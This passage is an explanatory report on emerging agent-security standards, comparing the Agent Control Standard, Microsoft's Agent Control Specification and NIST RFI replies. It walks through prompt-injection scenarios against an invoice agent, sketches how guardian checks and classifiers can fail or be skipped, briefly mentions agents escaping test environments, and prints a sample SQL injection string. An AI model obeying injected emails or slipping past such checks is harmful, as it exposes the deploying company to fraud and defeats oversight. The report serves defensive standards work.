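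The implementer therefore chooses the check, where to run it and what happens when it fails. The extensions framework could eventually carry the labels that Microsoft wants to propose.

The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body formed in December 2025, hosts MCP. *Three Standards Bodies Are Writing the Rules for Agent Infrastructure* (Hayes, 2026) reports that the foundation's membership grew from 146 in February to more than 290 in August, and that one of its eight working groups covers security and privacy. In June the foundation took on agentgateway, a project that can apply access policies to individual MCP tools. Such a policy could remove the mail tool from agents that don't need it, but the invoice agent does, so the company would also have to check the arguments that agent passes to the tool.

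The Agentic AI Foundation also describes a new rule that MCP features must remain for at least 12 months after the project marks them for removal. A company that builds its security checks on an interface needs roughly this kind of promise of stability. Hayes, writing for a small news site, found no formal coordination between the foundation, NIST and OWASP. Hayes listed four projects at the foundation, and neither ACS proposal was among them.

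### The Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard appeared on May 27, 2026, as version 0.1.0. Two staff members of Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, coordinated it at launch. The standard puts a separate "guardian agent" beside the working agent. For the forwarding email, the exchange would go roughly like this:

1. The model asks the mail tool to send the invoices to an outside address.
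2. The harness pauses and fires a hook, a message to the guardian that contains the tool's name, its arguments, the agent's identity and the earlier turns.
3. The guardian compares the request with the company's rules and returns a verdict.
4. The harness carries out the verdict before anything leaves the company.

The Agent Control Standard launch announcement lists three verdicts: allow, deny and modify. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) adds two more, asking about the action and deferring it. Fogel, who works at Pillar Security, one of the standard's founding contributors, writes that each security vendor decides how to implement its controls behind the shared interface. A guardian could presumably be a short list of rules or a language model, which would have the weaknesses of any model used as a judge.

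Besides tool calls, the harness also fires a hook when a session starts or ends, and when the agent retrieves knowledge, reads or writes memory, or starts a subagent. The company could use the memory hook to reject the forwarding email's note about a "backup" address before it enters a later session.

Hooks and verdicts make up the layer called Instrument. Another layer, Trace, records the agent's decisions in OpenTelemetry and OCSF, formats that many companies' monitoring systems already accept. The Inspect layer keeps an up-to-date inventory of the agent's models, tools, MCP servers and memory stores. If an MCP server appeared mid-session, the inventory should include it. That would help the company notice an unfamiliar source of tool descriptions, but not judge their contents.

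A simple deployment has to implement only a small mandatory core. Other features, such as the inventory and tracking where data came from, are optional profiles. This should make adoption easier, but two products could both support the standard even if only one of them tracks where an email came from.

A roadmap in a copy of the Agent Control Standard repository lists a sample guardian under version 1. Extending MCP to support deny and modify comes only in version 3, along with an agent that supports both. Stopping an action, which matters most for the forwarding email, was therefore among the last items planned. The roadmap is undated and the copy may lag behind the original, but it suggests that the early versions were mainly definitions.

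The project moved to OWASP, which announced the donation on September 2, 2026, and described it as a step from guidance towards "practical runtime enforcement" (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026). Moving the standard out of Zenity should reassure Zenity's competitors.

### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

Microsoft (2026) announced the Agent Control Specification on June 2. It is narrower than the Agent Control Standard and comes with more working code. The developer writes a manifest, a file that lists where checks run and which policy applies at each point. Policies are usually written in Rego or Cedar, existing languages for access rules. A program supplied by Microsoft evaluates the policy and returns a verdict, which the harness has to carry out.

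The specification has eight interception points (Microsoft's term is "intervention points"). The last column gives possible uses in the invoice agent.

| Interception point | When the harness calls the check | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Before a session begins | Refuse to start with an unapproved tool |
| `input` | When the user's request arrives | Check the employee's request |
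| `pre_model_call` | Before the context goes to the model | Look for invisible characters |
| `post_model_call` | After the model replies | Examine the proposed step |
| `pre_tool_call` | Before a tool runs | Check recipients and account numbers |
| `post_tool_call` | After a tool returns its result | Run an injection classifier on the emails |
| `output` | Before the final reply leaves | Remove secret keys |
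| `agent_shutdown` | Before the session closes | Complete the audit record |

None of the eight is specifically for memory. `pre_tool_call` covers the write if the agent saves notes through a tool, but if the harness saves them another way, they may bypass the policy.

### From manifest to "deny"

Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* works through a policy that stops an agent from emailing outsiders. The relevant part of the manifest, slightly shortened and with the policy renamed, is:

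```
intervention_points:
  pre_tool_call:
    policy_target: $.tool_call.args
    tool_name_from: $.tool_call.name
    policy: {id: recipient_rule}
tools:
  send_email: {clearance: internal}
```

This tells the program to run `recipient_rule` before each tool call, and where to find the tool's name and arguments. The rule, also shortened, is in Rego:

```
default verdict := {"decision": "allow"}

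verdict := {"decision": "deny",
            "reason": "external_recipient_blocked"} if {
  input.tool.name == "send_email"
  endswith(input.policy_target.value.to, "@example.net")
}
```

Suppose the model asks to send "Hello." to `partner@example.net`.

1. The harness stops before running the mail tool and submits a snapshot, a structured record of the current state. Here it contains the name `send_email`, the recipient and the message.
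2. Microsoft's program follows the paths in the manifest and builds a standard policy input. This has the same layout whichever framework the agent uses: the interception point, the value under examination, details of the tool, and any evidence from other checks.
3. The policy engine tests the rule's conditions. The tool is `send_email` and the address ends in `@example.net`, so both hold.
4. The rule returns "deny" with the reason `external_recipient_blocked`.
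5. The harness receives the verdict, raises an error and never runs the mail tool.

A Python harness and a Node harness can load the same manifest and policy, and Microsoft shows both reaching "deny" in its announcement. For a rule like this one, the specification lets a company write the rule once instead of rewriting it for each harness, though each harness needs an adapter that builds the snapshot.

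However, the example rule would not protect the invoice agent. It allows everything by default and blocks a single domain, so the agent could still email a fraudster at any other domain. The company should instead deny mail by default and allow only the accounts department. A November sample described by news.baeke.info (2026) has the same weakness, because it uses Microsoft's toolkit to allow every tool except a few that change files. Its author recommends denying by default in production, so that a tool added in an update can't run by accident.

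### When the check itself fails

Microsoft calls its specification "fail-closed", meaning that an error in the check blocks the action. In the tutorial, the reader points the manifest to a nonexistent tool name, and the program returns "deny". A crash in the policy engine also blocks the action.

Some existing guardrails have the opposite default. According to its documentation in October 2025, OpenAI's separate Guardrails library reported that nothing was wrong if a guardrail couldn't run, for example because the developer had misspelled the name of its model, and the agent continued. Developers had to turn on a strict mode to get an error. OpenAI called the default "fail-safe", although a security engineer would probably call it "fail-open".

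A drawback of failing closed is that an outage in the policy engine would stop the morning's invoices. Failing closed also covers only errors that Microsoft's program can detect. The program stores nothing between calls and has access only to what the harness puts in the snapshot. If the harness skips a check or ignores a verdict, the program cannot block the action. *Tutorial 55* describes the harness as the enforcement point for this reason. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a guide to the larger toolkit that contains the specification, adds that the toolkit works at the level of Python software rather than the operating system, so developers should still run agents in separate containers.

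### Classifiers as evidence

A policy can also use results from classifiers, language models or other services, which the manifest can name as "annotators". The program runs the annotators first and puts their results in the policy input. At `post_tool_call`, for instance, a classifier could score the forwarding email for signs of injection, and the policy could reject the email if its score exceeds a threshold.

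The specification is perhaps most useful for the bank-account email. At `pre_tool_call`, an annotator could look up each supplier's account number in the company's own records. If a number on the payment list differed, the policy could return "escalate". The harness would then have to send the list to a person for approval, or block it if nobody was available. The company still has to decide to make this comparison, but the specification provides a standard place for it.

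Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* describes the decisions as deterministic. This is true only in the sense that the same snapshot and annotator results always produce the same verdict. A classifier's result is one of those inputs, so if the classifier wrongly scores the forwarding email as harmless, a deterministic policy will still let it through.

The specification can also use labels for the source and confidentiality of data, as FIDES does. The harness has to track the labels itself and include them in every snapshot, so a missing label is as serious here as in Microsoft's Agent Framework.

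### How the two proposals compare

| | Agent Control Standard | Agent Control Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Hooks and verdicts, event traces, inventory of components | Policy decisions at eight points, with evidence and labels |
| First announced | May 27, 2026 | June 2, 2026 |
| Published version | 0.1.0 at launch | Manifest version 0.3.1-beta; public preview |
| Control of the project | OWASP, after a donation announced in September | Microsoft, within its Agent Governance Toolkit |
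| Licence | MIT | MIT |
| Verdicts | Permit, deny, modify, ask, defer | Allow, deny, transform, escalate, warn |
| Named supporters | Zenity, Pillar Security, WitnessAI | CrewAI, IBM, KPMG, Arize AI and others |

The verdicts overlap enough that someone could probably write a translator between them. "Modify" is close to "transform", and "ask" is close to "escalate". Only Microsoft has "warn", which lets the action proceed and records a warning, and only the Agent Control Standard has "defer".

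No public document shows that the projects had merged by November 2026. Their names have already caused confusion. Kim's *Microsoft ACS SDK* appears to treat them as two names for one project. Microsoft added to the confusion in October by announcing "Guardian Agents" as part of its own security system, Project Perception, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray from the job* (2026).

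Microsoft's specification has also diverged from its earlier version. Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* lists changes from this "upstream" version, which handled redaction through separate "effects". The toolkit replaced these with the "transform" verdict and added support for Cedar. A policy that redacts text under the earlier version would therefore need rewriting, which the specification is meant to make unnecessary. The project warns that the specification may change further before general release.

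There is little evidence that either proposal has been widely adopted. KPMG and the network security company Aviatrix describe taking part in a private preview of Microsoft's specification. IBM says only that it has built agents for clients through its experience with the specification. The open-source lead at CrewAI, an agent framework, supports the specification's direction but doesn't announce built-in support. On the same page of endorsements, the security company Zscaler discusses only its own products. Microsoft supplies adapters that plug into frameworks' existing hooks, so the frameworks' developers don't have to adopt anything. This is quicker than persuading them, but an adapter can't add a hook that a framework lacks. Pillar Security says it is adopting the other proposal, the Agent Control Standard, across its platform.

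Besides these two proposals and Gen's AARTS, *Agent Harness Protocol (AHP) v2.3* offers a common protocol for supervising agents, also on the grounds that policies don't transfer between frameworks. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber promotes a specification called AARM, and the newsletter's author is joining the AARM project as a co-lead. On October 28, Cisco released Project Quarry, an open-source rule language for detecting multi-step attacks in records of an agent's activity, according to Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture* (2026). Quarry does a somewhat different job, but it gives security teams another language for writing rules.

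### What a conforming check has to detect

Both ACS proposals specify where a check runs and how it returns its result, but neither appears to specify what a content check must detect or how often it must be correct. The Agent Control Standard leaves the implementation to each vendor. In Microsoft's specification, a manifest names a classifier and the text it should examine, but has no field for a minimum detection rate.

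Microsoft's conformance tests wouldn't expose a classifier that gives every email a score of zero. A developer could connect it at `post_tool_call`, the harness could call it every time, and the policy could return a correctly formatted "allow" for the forwarding email. The tests check that different versions of Microsoft's software give the same verdict for the same snapshot, and here every version would return "allow".

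AARM comes closer to a pass-or-fail standard. According to Resilient Cyber, it focuses on actions and has conformance requirements that an assessor can evaluate objectively. An assessor could use them to establish that a system stops a forbidden email before it is sent, but they are less suited to deciding whether the supplier's letter that prompted the email was deceptive.

OWASP's own memory checker illustrates the lack of a common test for content checks. Its developers tested it on 55 cases they assembled themselves. It caught 37 of 40 attacks and raised no false alarms on 15 harmless samples, but with so few samples, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 18%. Tests with attackers who know the rules were planned but had not been run. Help Net Security reports these limits, which are normal for a young project, but neither ACS proposal gives a buyer a way to compare the results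 with another vendor's.

A common interface is still worth having. It would let a company replace a weak classifier without rebuilding its agent, and run two classifiers on the same emails to see which misses more. An auditor could confirm from the logs that a check ran and that the harness acted on the result. Fogel compares the Agent Control Standard to OpenTelemetry, which gave software vendors a shared way to report what their programs do. The comparison is fair, but OpenTelemetry never specified how many errors a program may make, and a common interface for checks likewise wouldn't specify how much a classifier may miss.

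## Why vendors have not agreed on content checks

A common interface would let a company replace one content check with another, but vendors haven't agreed on how good a check must be. There are at least eight plausible reasons. Vendors and their associations state some of them openly, and the rest are inferences from what companies sell and how they behave.

The replies to NIST's request for information on agent security are the best record of what companies want. They date from March 2026, before developers disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments, so some positions may have changed.

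### What the industry asked NIST for

Two of the replies come from the model developer Anthropic (2026) and the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for model developers. Two more come from trade groups with a wider membership, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet (2026), a network of technology executives. *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) comes from the OpenID Foundation, a group of digital identity specialists that maintains widely used standards for logging in to websites and apps.

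| Reply | What it wants standardised or published | What it wants left flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Terms for agents' failures, ways to measure security, reusable test environments, a vetting process for tool directories | Agent designs and product-level controls |
| Frontier Model Forum | Repeatable evaluation methods, guidance on tool access and on agents that work together | No specific request |
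| CCIA | Open-source evaluation tools, documentation of models' safety limits, required safety outcomes | How companies build and deploy agents |
| TechNet | Agent identification, voluntary benchmarks and test methods | Architectures and the choice of controls |
| OpenID Foundation | Agent identities, signed descriptions of tools, maximum lifetimes for credentials | Room for rapid development, without heavy regulation |

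None of the five asks for a standard that specifies what a content check must catch. TechNet comes closest by listing robustness against prompt injection among the outcomes that guidance could measure, but it suggests no figure.

The OpenID Foundation group asks for explicit limits on how long agents' credentials stay valid, in most cases minutes. Its members had seen agents use access tokens that stayed valid for four months. An auditor can check such a limit by reading the token's expiry time, but can't determine a content filter's failure rate just by inspecting the filter.

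In Perplexity's reply to NIST, Li and colleagues ask for a layered reference architecture that developers and auditors could use as a checklist. One of its layers is defences on incoming text. An auditor could then object to an agent with no content check, but still not to one with a poor check.

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 80 substantive filings. Its list of the most common concrete requests includes agent identity, a deterministic enforcement layer and standardised evaluation, but not a minimum score for detectors, although an individual filing may have proposed one.

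Many of these organisations represent companies that would have to meet a standard, so their preference for tests over requirements is unsurprising. But several of them want a standard for agent identity, so they don't object to standards in general.

### Harm that depends on the task

A filter that reads only a piece of text can't determine whether it is harmful, because that depends on what the user asked for. Anthropic similarly says that agents' failures in general depend on the deployment, the user's intent and the consequences. No definition can settle those in advance. This explanation is well documented, and the experiment with paired business emails supports it.

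However, a test can supply the task along with the text. A benchmark for invoice agents could state what the employee asked for and include the company's supplier records. Even the bank-account email would then have a right answer, which is to hold the payment until someone has checked the new number.

Because content checking depends on the task, there can be no general pass mark for filters that read text in isolation, but there could still be a common test for a particular kind of agent. Anthropic similarly considers classifiers fairly well suited to standardised evaluation, but thinks product-level controls, such as permission dialogs, are harder to standardise from outside.

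### Scores that don't last

Attackers revise their text, so a content check's good test score may mean little a few months later. TechNet similarly argues against one-off compliance tests because models, tools and prompts keep changing. Li and colleagues warn that fixed tests make defences look better than they are, as happened with Meta SecAlign. A certificate based on a fixed test would therefore be misleading even when first issued.

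A standard could instead set the test procedure and let the attacks change. It might specify what the attacker can see, how many attempts are allowed and how often a new team must repeat the test. Companies already buy penetration tests on similar terms, hiring attackers to try to break into their systems.

This would be harder to run than a fixed benchmark. A skilled team will find more weaknesses than an unskilled one, so two laboratories could give the same product different scores. It would also be expensive. According to Anthropic, a realistic assessment currently needs custom engineering every time, so companies rarely do one and can't easily compare the results.

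### Secret detectors

An attacker with a copy of a classifier can try thousands of wordings against it in private, so companies don't see the failed attempts. David C advises companies to watch for failed tool calls because attackers usually have to refine an attack, and their early failures may reveal them.

CCIA argues that any mandatory public disclosure must not give attackers a "roadmap" to a model's weaknesses. Vendors may keep their detectors private for the same reason, but this is an inference, since CCIA was discussing documentation for models.

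Keeping detectors secret probably gives less protection than this suggests. Some classifiers, such as Meta's PromptGuard, are already public, and attacks developed against one model often work on another. More importantly, a common test doesn't require anyone to publish a detector, because a laboratory could keep both the detector and the test attacks private and publish only the failure rates.

### Several companies, one email

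The forwarding email passes through products from several companies. The mail service can identify which server sent it. The harness sets the email's position in the context, and the model then follows its instructions or ignores them. Only the company that deployed the agent knows who should receive its invoices. A check at any one of these points lacks information available at another.

Several replies document this problem. Anthropic divides an agent into model, tools, harness and execution environment, and says that controls on each catch different failures. The OpenID Foundation group found that some monitoring products can no longer monitor an MCP connection when it switches from ordinary web requests to WebSocket, a protocol for continuous two-way traffic. A filter that depended on such a product would stop receiving the messages, even if its classifier were perfect.

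Testing each part separately doesn't solve this. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, warns that a scheme that certifies only individual components could approve a system whose agents each follow the rules but together cause harm.

Divided responsibility explains the missing labels, which have to pass between companies, better than it explains the lack of comparable test results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each make a model, a harness and some tools, so they could agree on a test for their own complete products without waiting for anyone else. So far they haven't.

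### Competing products

Vendors sell their detectors or use them to make their agents more attractive, so a vendor whose detector would do badly in a common test has a reason to avoid the test. This explanation is mostly inferred. The OpenID Foundation group writes that competition favours "walled-garden strategies over cross-vendor coordination", but it is discussing interoperability in general.

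A related risk, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam, is that if NIST adopts one company's design, every competitor has to adapt its products to it, and compliance costs are hardest on small firms. They add that even a voluntary standard can become unavoidable once courts, insurers and government buyers rely on it. A vendor might therefore reasonably resist a standard even if its own product is good. But Wallsten and Oh Lam also think the market is currently too fragmented for one company's preferences to dominate.

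Competition between vendors also gives some of them a reason to want a common test. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan competition, and Anthropic asks for results that buyers can compare across the industry. Sandboxing became common practice even though companies that sell sandboxes also compete. None of the replies describes a vendor blocking a standard to protect its detector.

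### Delay, expense and blocked work

Li and colleagues report that some detectors need a lot of computing power or an expensive model, and that small delays add up over a long task. If each tool call needs a 0.3-second check and an agent makes 200 calls, the user waits an extra minute. False alarms are a further drawback.

Sandboxes are much easier to sell than content checks. Users immediately notice that a sandboxed agent asks for fewer approvals, while a content check mostly makes the agent slower. The benefit of content checks may also have looked small in March 2026, when Anthropic wrote that most attackers still made more money from phishing and ransomware than they could from attacking agents.

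Content checks are documented to cause delays and block work, which explains fairly well why some developers leave them out. It doesn't explain why vendors lack a common way to measure the checks, because buyers need comparable figures more when a check has these drawbacks than when it has none.

### Designs that change the agent

The designs that give the strongest guarantees, such as CaMeL, aren't filters that a company can add to an existing agent. David C cites a rule that shows why, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

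Under this rule, once the invoice agent had read a supplier's email, it could do only what that supplier may do. It could no longer open another supplier's invoice, so the developer would have to split the work between several models or processes. The rule is short and an auditor could test it, but most existing agents would fail it.

The work of rebuilding may have put vendors off, but this is an inference. Li and colleagues give a different reason, which is that it is hard to list every legitimate sequence of actions in advance. Microsoft and GitHub have also added parts of such a design to existing products as optional features, so vendors don't always have to start again. In any case, vendors could agree on how to test ordinary detectors while these designs mature.

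### A young field

The reason the industry gives most often is that the field is young. The Frontier Model Forum calls agent security "nascent", and CCIA says methods for evaluating agents are in their infancy. TechNet fears that premature mandates could lock in security methods before anyone knows which work best. *Agent Security RFI*, a reply from outside the industry, also says that the field lacks mature frameworks. It gives more weight to the risk of waiting, and predicts that adoption will either stall or continue unchecked until a serious breach forces a correction.

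The field's youth does not fully explain why vendors have not agreed on content checks, since sandboxing became common practice in the same field. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) spread even faster. Anthropic released it in late 2024, other companies adopted it within months, and it moved to an independent foundation about a year later. Vendors can evidently agree quickly when a shared design helps them all sell products. Prompt injection has had a name since 2022, so they have had time to start work on a standard for content checks.

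The newness of content checking is a more convincing reason for the lack of a pass mark, because a standards body can't sensibly set a minimum score before people trust the test.

### SQL injection had a cure

Older security problems help to show which of these explanations matter most. In SQL injection, a program builds a database command by pasting in text from a stranger:

```
SELECT amount FROM invoices WHERE supplier = '[name]'
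```

If a stranger enters `x' OR '1'='1` as the name, the quotation mark after `x` ends the name early. The database reads the rest as part of the command, and because 1 always equals 1, it returns every supplier's invoices.

A parameterised query prevents this. The developer writes `WHERE supplier = ?` and sends the name separately. The database then searches for a supplier with that exact name and doesn't run any SQL the name contains.

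David C objects that a language model has no boundary between commands and data for developers to enforce. Detectors, training and marks around untrusted text all try to add one. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In his view, a company that can't tolerate the remaining risk may need to do the job without a language model. He also warns buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

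If he is right, no content check can have a standard as simple as "use parameterised queries", which an auditor can verify by reading the code. But his argument applies to the model, and developers can still enforce a boundary around the model. Designs that track the source of each value can enforce a rule of the same kind, such as "no text from outside may choose the recipient of an email".

The history of SQL injection also suggests that a fix isn't enough by itself. Researchers first described the attack in the 1990s, but David C writes that attacks peaked around 2010, when few of the websites that relied on SQL had dealt with the risk. It took about a decade of breaches to produce better defaults.

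### Email and antivirus had none

Email has common standards for checking where a message came from, but none for checking whether its content is honest. SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a domain's digital signature to a message. DMARC checks that SPF or DKIM passed for a domain that matches the one in the visible "From" address, and lets that domain's owner say what receivers should do when neither did. A mail server can record the results in a standard header for other software to read.

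These three checks do not establish whether a message is spam, and a spammer who owns a domain can pass all of them. Each large mail provider uses its own spam filters and keeps the details private. After decades of email, companies have agreed on how to verify who sent a message but not on how to judge its content. The newness of AI agents is therefore a weak explanation for why vendors have no common detector.

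Email also shows that divided responsibility needn't prevent agreement. In 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, which gave thousands of separate companies a reason to adopt them. The makers of the most popular harnesses could put similar pressure on tool providers to supply labels.

Antivirus software is an even closer comparison. Its makers compete, keep much of their detection secret and face attackers who test new malware against their products before releasing it. They never agreed on a detector, but they did agree on parts of the testing:

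- The EICAR test file is a harmless string of 68 characters that antivirus products detect by convention. It shows that a scanner is running, though not that it is any good.
- The VB100 award long required a product to detect every sample on a list of malware in circulation and raise no false alarms on a set of clean files.
- The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, which vendors and testers formed in 2008, publishes rules for how testers should conduct a test and disclose their methods.

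This agreement was sometimes contentious. In 2018 the testing company NSS Labs sued the organisation and three antivirus vendors, alleging they had conspired to restrict independent tests. A group of vendors that writes the rules for testing its own products will always face that suspicion.

Antivirus makers accepted common tests despite competition, secrecy and adaptive attackers, so these factors probably don't fully explain why agent vendors haven't agreed on content checks. The main difference is that most malware is harmful on any computer, while the same sentence can be an attack on one agent and a legitimate instruction to another, depending on the task. An agent test therefore has to include the task, the tools and the company's rules, which makes it slower to build and harder to share. This difficulty and the division of work between companies probably explain more of the lack of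 agreement than commercial rivalry does.

### What vendors could standardise now

Several parts of a content standard don't depend on anyone sharing a detector:

| Part | Who wants it or is working on it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the source of content | Microsoft, for MCP; OpenID Foundation, for signed descriptions of tools | A few registries could gain control over which tools count as trusted |
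| Verdict formats | The two ACS projects | Anthropic doubts that outsiders can easily standardise product-level controls |
| Test methods | Anthropic, Frontier Model Forum, CCIA, TechNet and Li and colleagues | Tests of single components may miss failures of the whole system |
| Published failure rates | Anthropic wants comparable results | CCIA fears that mandatory disclosures could help attackers |
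| A minimum score | None of the five replies in the first table, nor Perplexity's | TechNet opposes premature mandates |

Labels have wide support, and none of the replies discussed here opposes them. Besides the OpenID Foundation group, Wallsten and Oh Lam name Nielsen, Cloudflare and a project for signing messages between agents among those who treat provenance as a security matter. TechNet does object to "pay to play" schemes for identifying agents, and the same objection would apply if a tool provider had to buy a trust mark before any harness would accept its labels. The OpenID Foundation group acknowledges that its federation standard, which distributes this kind of signed information, doesn't address prompt injection.

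Verdict formats are technically the easiest part to standardize, since the two ACS proposals already overlap. Windows has had a similar interface since 2015, which lets a program pass content to whichever antivirus product the user has installed. Microsoft could introduce it alone because it controls Windows. No company has that much control over agent harnesses, so the rival projects will have to merge or one will have to displace the others.

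Test methods have the most support and some public work behind them. May slides from NIST (2026) describe tests of agent hijacking that use realistic environments, realistic attackers and automated attacks, along with voluntary hands-on testing of US products. Anthropic thinks formal bodies are too slow and wants industry-led foundations to write the standards, with government observing or advising. That may be the quickest way to a common test, but buyers would have more reason to trust the results if someone other than the vendors chose the attacks.

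An easy first step would be a harmless test string, like EICAR's, that every content check would flag by agreement. An auditor could send it through the supplier mailbox to see whether the check was connected and whether the harness acted on the verdict. This test would expose the classifier that scores every email zero, which Microsoft's conformance tests would miss. It wouldn't measure how well a check handles real attacks.

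Disagreement is most likely over publishing failure rates. The OpenID Foundation group complains that model providers rarely document how susceptible their models are to prompt injection. Some developers now publish figures in their system cards, but they test with different sets of attacks. Anthropic would accept measurement requirements in regulation "where appropriate", while CCIA is wary of what mandatory disclosure might reveal. The form of the disclosure could resolve much of this disagreement. A statement that attackers broke 4 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts each is useful to a buyer and doesn't reveal which wording worked.
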